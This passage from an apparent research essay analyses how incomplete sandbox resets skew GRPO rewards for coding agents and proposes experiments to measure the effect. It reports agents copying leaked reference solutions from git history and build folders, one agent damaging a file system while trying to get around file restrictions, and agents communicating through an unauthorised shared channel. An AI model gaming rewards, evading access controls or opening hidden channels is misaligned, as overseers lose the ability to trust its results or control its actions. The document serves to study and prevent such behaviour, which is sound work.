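where the mean and standard deviation come from the eight rewards. A positive advantage makes everything the policy did in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If four attempts pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so passes get +1 and failures get −1. Now suppose a leftover server occupies a port that the tests need, and one correct attempt fails. The mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The table shows this case and two others:

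| Results in the group | Passes | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results correct | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct attempt wrongly fails | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One failing attempt passes by copying a leftover solution | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| The same, on a task that no attempt could solve | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the second row, the correct attempt's advantage drops from +1 to about −0.77, so the update discourages a working solution. The other seven attempts were scored correctly, but their advantages change too. The remaining passes rise to about +1.29, and the real failures are penalized less than they should be.

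Leftover answers affect learned behaviour most on tasks the policy can't yet solve, as the last row shows. Without the leftover solution, all eight attempts would fail and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The attempt that copies the solution gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

Clustered errors can also create a training signal when there should be none. If all eight attempts are correct but a defective pod gives four of them a zero, those four get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1. The policy then learns to prefer some correct solutions over others for no reason.

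### Random errors and errors that favour one approach

Suppose each result flips with probability e, whatever the agent did. A behaviour that should pass with probability p then earns an average reward of

e + (1 − 2e)p.

Random errors at rate e multiply the reward gap between a better and a worse behaviour by 1 − 2e, so a 1% error rate shrinks the gap by 2%. The better behaviour still earns more, so the errors make learning slower and noisier but don't change its direction on average.

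Leftover state often affects some approaches more than others. Suppose there are two ways to fix a bug, both correct 60% of the time, and only the first opens a network port. If a leftover server occupies that port in one container in ten, the first approach passes 54% of the time and the second still passes 60%. Training will favour the second approach, although it is no better. Collecting more episodes won't average this error out, because it always favours the second approach.

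### When training rewards a search for leftovers

Training can reward searching for leftover state if some of that state is useful, using it makes a pass more likely, and the reward counts that pass. The policy must also search occasionally, because the update can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. This last condition is easy to meet in coding tasks, where listing folders and reading a repository's history are normal steps.

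Let p be the chance of passing without help, q the chance that a search finds a usable solution, and c the pass rate lost to the time spent searching. Searching pays if

(1 − p)q > c.

Suppose q is 2% and searching takes almost no effort. Searching then raises the policy's pass rate from 50% to 51% on one task, but nearly doubles it on a harder task, from 2% to just under 4%. No lab has published q for its agents' sandboxes, and it can't be calculated from the survival rates in the previous section.

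Leftovers from building the environments have met all three conditions. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned rewards by using reference code they found in these leftovers, in both training and evaluation. In one Django task, a model retrieved the fix from the repository's git history. In another environment, a model copied the missing code from a build folder. The researchers then removed the revealing history, build products, installed copies of the project and parallel source folders. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, also reports that agents used git history during training to find the commit with the reference solution.

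These leftovers came with the environment, so a perfect reset would have restored them. They are still good evidence about searching, because a solution file is equally useful whether an environment builder or an earlier agent left it.

Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek observed broader searches, in which agents looked for leftover answers in the platform's logs and managed files, package mirrors they could reach, and existing implementations in newer software releases. DeepSeek responded by restricting access to files, internal communication channels and the network. One agent then tried to get around the file restrictions and damaged the file system badly enough to force a shutdown.

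The DeepSeek report shows that agents searched for leftover state, but it gives no counts and doesn't compare the policy before and after training, so it doesn't show that earlier rewards from using such state taught them to search. Huang and colleagues note that checking only the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

### Changing the reward after a search succeeds

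A trainer can remove the reward for copying if it detects the copying in time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from Xiaomi, describes a grading agent that compares the attempts in a group. If the agent confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, the trainer sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the group's statistics. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, instead excludes confirmed cases from training.

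The two methods teach different things. Take the group in which four attempts pass honestly and a fifth copies a solution. Under the GRPO formula above, the copying attempt gets +0.77 if nobody notices. Setting its reward to zero changes this to −1, so the update discourages copying. Excluding the attempt only prevents the update from encouraging it. (MiMo's version of the advantage leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

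Before MiMo's final training run, the developers used a separate agent to look for exploitable environments and repaired what it found. During the run, detected reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts. This suggests that careful preparation can keep the problem small, but the figure leaves out undetected cases. A batch had about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just below 2% would still mean nearly 500 detected cases per batch.

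### When training rewards leaving something behind

An agent could also learn to leave useful files for later episodes. This also requires that later episodes benefit from the files and that the benefit count in the update that reinforces leaving them.

Standard training blocks the second condition. Suppose episode 1 leaves a solution and episode 2 uses it to pass. In simplified form, the update is

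A₁ ∇ log π(episode 1) + A₂ ∇ log π(episode 2),

where π(episode) is the probability that the policy produces that episode's actions, and ∇ log π is the change to the weights that makes those actions more likely. The extra reward raises A₂, which multiplies only the actions of episode 2. The policy learns that reading the solution was useful. It doesn't learn that writing it was useful, and the writing may have used time that episode 1 needed.

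Within a GRPO group, an attempt can lower its own advantage by leaving behind state that helps another attempt pass. If four of eight attempts pass and one of them leaves a solution that turns a fifth attempt into a pass, the advantage of the attempt that left it falls from +1 to +0.77, because the group's average reward rises while its own reward stays the same.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the general form of this argument. It studies learning systems that can change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its users more predictable. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues a revealed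 incentive when it actually behaves that way.

Incomplete resets can create an incentive to leave useful files for later episodes, and assigning credit per episode hides that incentive. Krueger and colleagues mainly argue that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive even if the reward stays the same.

They tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

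| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as writing a note takes time now and helps a later episode. A learner that considers only the current reward should defect. Learners trained with a simple policy-gradient method almost always defected.

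The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Selection over several rounds could favour learners that benefited from their own earlier cooperation, even though each learner's updates ignored future rewards.

Some cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Q-learning, another learning method, supports this explanation because it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it had no outer selection and considered only the current reward.

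These were toy problems, so the rates don't carry over to language models. But the results show that a trainer can't assume an incentive stays hidden just because each update uses only the current reward.

### How credit could reach the act of leaving

Correlation could have a similar effect in agent training. Suppose one of eight attempts starts in a container with an old solution. The agent reads the solution, passes, and adds a note. If the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives every action in the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65. This reinforces writing the note as well as reading the solution, although only the reading helped. If all eight attempts had started from the same state, this particular advantage would have disappeared.

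Choosing between training runs can also act as an outer loop. Suppose a lab trains several policies, each with its own pool of recycled containers, and keeps the policy with the highest training reward. A policy that leaves useful notes in its containers makes its later episodes easier, so the lab is more likely to keep it. Evaluating every policy in new containers removes this advantage.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner receives the benefit of each action. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% in one. Swapping did not work well in their simulated news recommender. In sandboxes, it would also expose one run to state left by another, so a complete reset is the better remedy.

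Some training methods deliberately assign credit across tasks. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of tasks in the same environment. Between tasks, the model writes a hint that the system adds to its later prompts. The return for each episode includes the rewards from later tasks, so a hint gets credit when it helps the model with those tasks.

In one of the games, an agent moves across a grid using four actions whose directions it has to discover. Training raised the success rate on the first task from about 18% to 45%. On the fourth task, with the model's own hints available, the rate rose from 28% to 76%. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to leave useful information when training credits it for doing so. But the method gave the model a dedicated step for writing hints, so this result doesn't show that a policy would start leaving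 files in sandboxes unprompted.

A policy may also have learned to save notes in earlier training where doing so was useful. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gives each episode a private workspace that persists when the system replaces the model's active context. Saving notes there can help the same episode succeed, so ordinary per-episode rewards can reinforce the habit. If such a policy later worked in a recycled container and the reset missed its notes, the next agent could find them, even though training had never rewarded the policy for helping another episode.

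### What comparisons between training runs show

No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy with complete and incomplete resets and then counted how often it searches for leftover state or leaves files behind. The closest comparisons either measured success rates instead or changed more than the reset.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* describes training on phones that deliberately keeps some state between episodes. It compares standard resets with a protocol in which the agent itself prepares the phone before a task and cleans up afterwards, and must complete each phase before moving on. With eight tasks on 16 phones, the success rate on the main tasks was similar under both methods, and the agent also improved at preparing and cleaning up. Training can therefore reward an agent for removing its traces if that is part of the task. The experiment did not test whether agents learned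 to exploit the state that remained.

Yan and colleagues at Amazon ran a more careful comparison. They set the method and analysis before training, then trained six pairs of models for 150 steps each. In each pair, one model was trained with the original grading system and the other with a package of changes that included checked reuse of grading pods. They then tested every model on 112 tasks outside the training set, with eight attempts per task and a new pod for every grading.

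The models trained with the package solved 46.1% of attempts on average, compared with 48.4% for those trained without it, a difference of −2.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.22 to −0.43). The models trained with the package scored lower in five pairs and tied in one. An exact test that uses only the direction and size of the paired differences gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five non-zero differences.

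This result can't be blamed on reuse, because the package changed three things at once:

- It removed three tasks that failed a check before training, leaving 86 of 89.
- It graded from a small pool with checked reuse, which made about half of the gradings wait for a new pod.
- It added authentication to the pooled grading pods.

The removed tasks had supplied 2.5% of the graded results used to train the other models, so the two sets of models learned from different data. The waiting may also have mattered, since the trainer updates the model from whichever groups finish first. Shadow grading also gives reason to doubt that residue was responsible, because all four of its disagreements involved unreliable tests.

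The comparison also does not test whether agents learn to search for and exploit residue, because the package reused only grading pods. The agents always worked in new sandboxes, where no earlier agent could have left anything. Testing this would require reusing the agents' own sandboxes.

### A habit of acquiring things, or mostly noise?

The more worrying possibility is that agents learn a general habit from leftover state. Suppose old solutions help with some tasks, leftover access tokens with others, and notes from earlier agents with others again. In all the successful attempts, the agent gathers whatever it finds in the environment, whether or not the task calls for it. A policy that learned to do this could keep looking for files, access and credentials after training, in places where taking them does damage.

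Some evidence fits this account. The DeepSeek agents searched several kinds of places, and at least one kept trying after the platform closed an easier route. OpenAI believes training reinforced its agents' unauthorised communication through a shared package store. But neither case shows whether the agents learned a general habit or a collection of specific tricks. An agent may have learned to check git history on coding tasks without becoming more likely to take a credential elsewhere.

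Another possibility is that reinforcement learning taught these agents little about searching. Developers routinely read old commits, logs and installed libraries, and language models learn from large amounts of text about programming, so a policy could already have the habit before reinforcement learning starts.

A policy may not learn an exploit even when one is available. During Amazon's production campaigns, the grader did not exclude test-configuration files from patches, so agents could have used them to bypass the tests. Yan and colleagues searched 211,625 attempts from these campaigns for such files. Ten rewarded attempts contained one, but none of the files had changed the result. The search covered two of the four campaigns and four runs from each of the other two. It is good evidence that this exploit did not spread through those runs.

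Faulty tests are a simpler and better-supported explanation for grading errors than residue. Two of Amazon's tasks had official tests that accepted an empty patch. In one campaign that did not reuse sandboxes, stricter tests showed that 19 to 23% of the passes on these tasks were wrong, which came to 0.31–0.37% of all the campaign's results. Under optimistic assumptions, Amazon's shadow grading showed that residue changed at most about 0.08% of gradings in recycled pods. Ordinary test faults can therefore cause more grading errors than residue does in a well-checked grading pool.

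Such faults also have ordinary remedies. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which trains software agents, grades each patch in a fresh sandbox, as Amazon does by default, using tests that the evaluator controls. It also removes later commits and git's record of earlier work from the agent's repository, and audits attempts for answers from outside. These extra steps are needed because grading in a fresh sandbox fixes contaminated tests but still rewards copied solutions.

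The noise explanation is less convincing for the agents' own sandboxes. The searches described in *Maco-RL* and *Agent Lightning v1.0* led directly to passing solutions, and GRPO reinforces whatever precedes a pass. Repeated rewards of this kind would probably make a policy search more often. It is much less certain how far that habit would extend beyond the training tasks.

A direct test would train three sets of models on the same tasks. The first would always start in new sandboxes, the second in used sandboxes with useful residue, and the third in used sandboxes with only irrelevant residue. The third set would separate the effect of finding something useful from the effect of a messier environment. Researchers would then put each model in a clean sandbox, plant a few files and credentials that the task did not need, and count how often the model searched for them, used them or left notes.

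Such an experiment would need about 1,100 test episodes per set to detect a rise in searching from 2% to 4% of episodes, using the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The training would cost far more than the testing, because each set would need more than one model. Across Amazon's six pairs, the difference between the two models ranged from zero to more than five percentage points.
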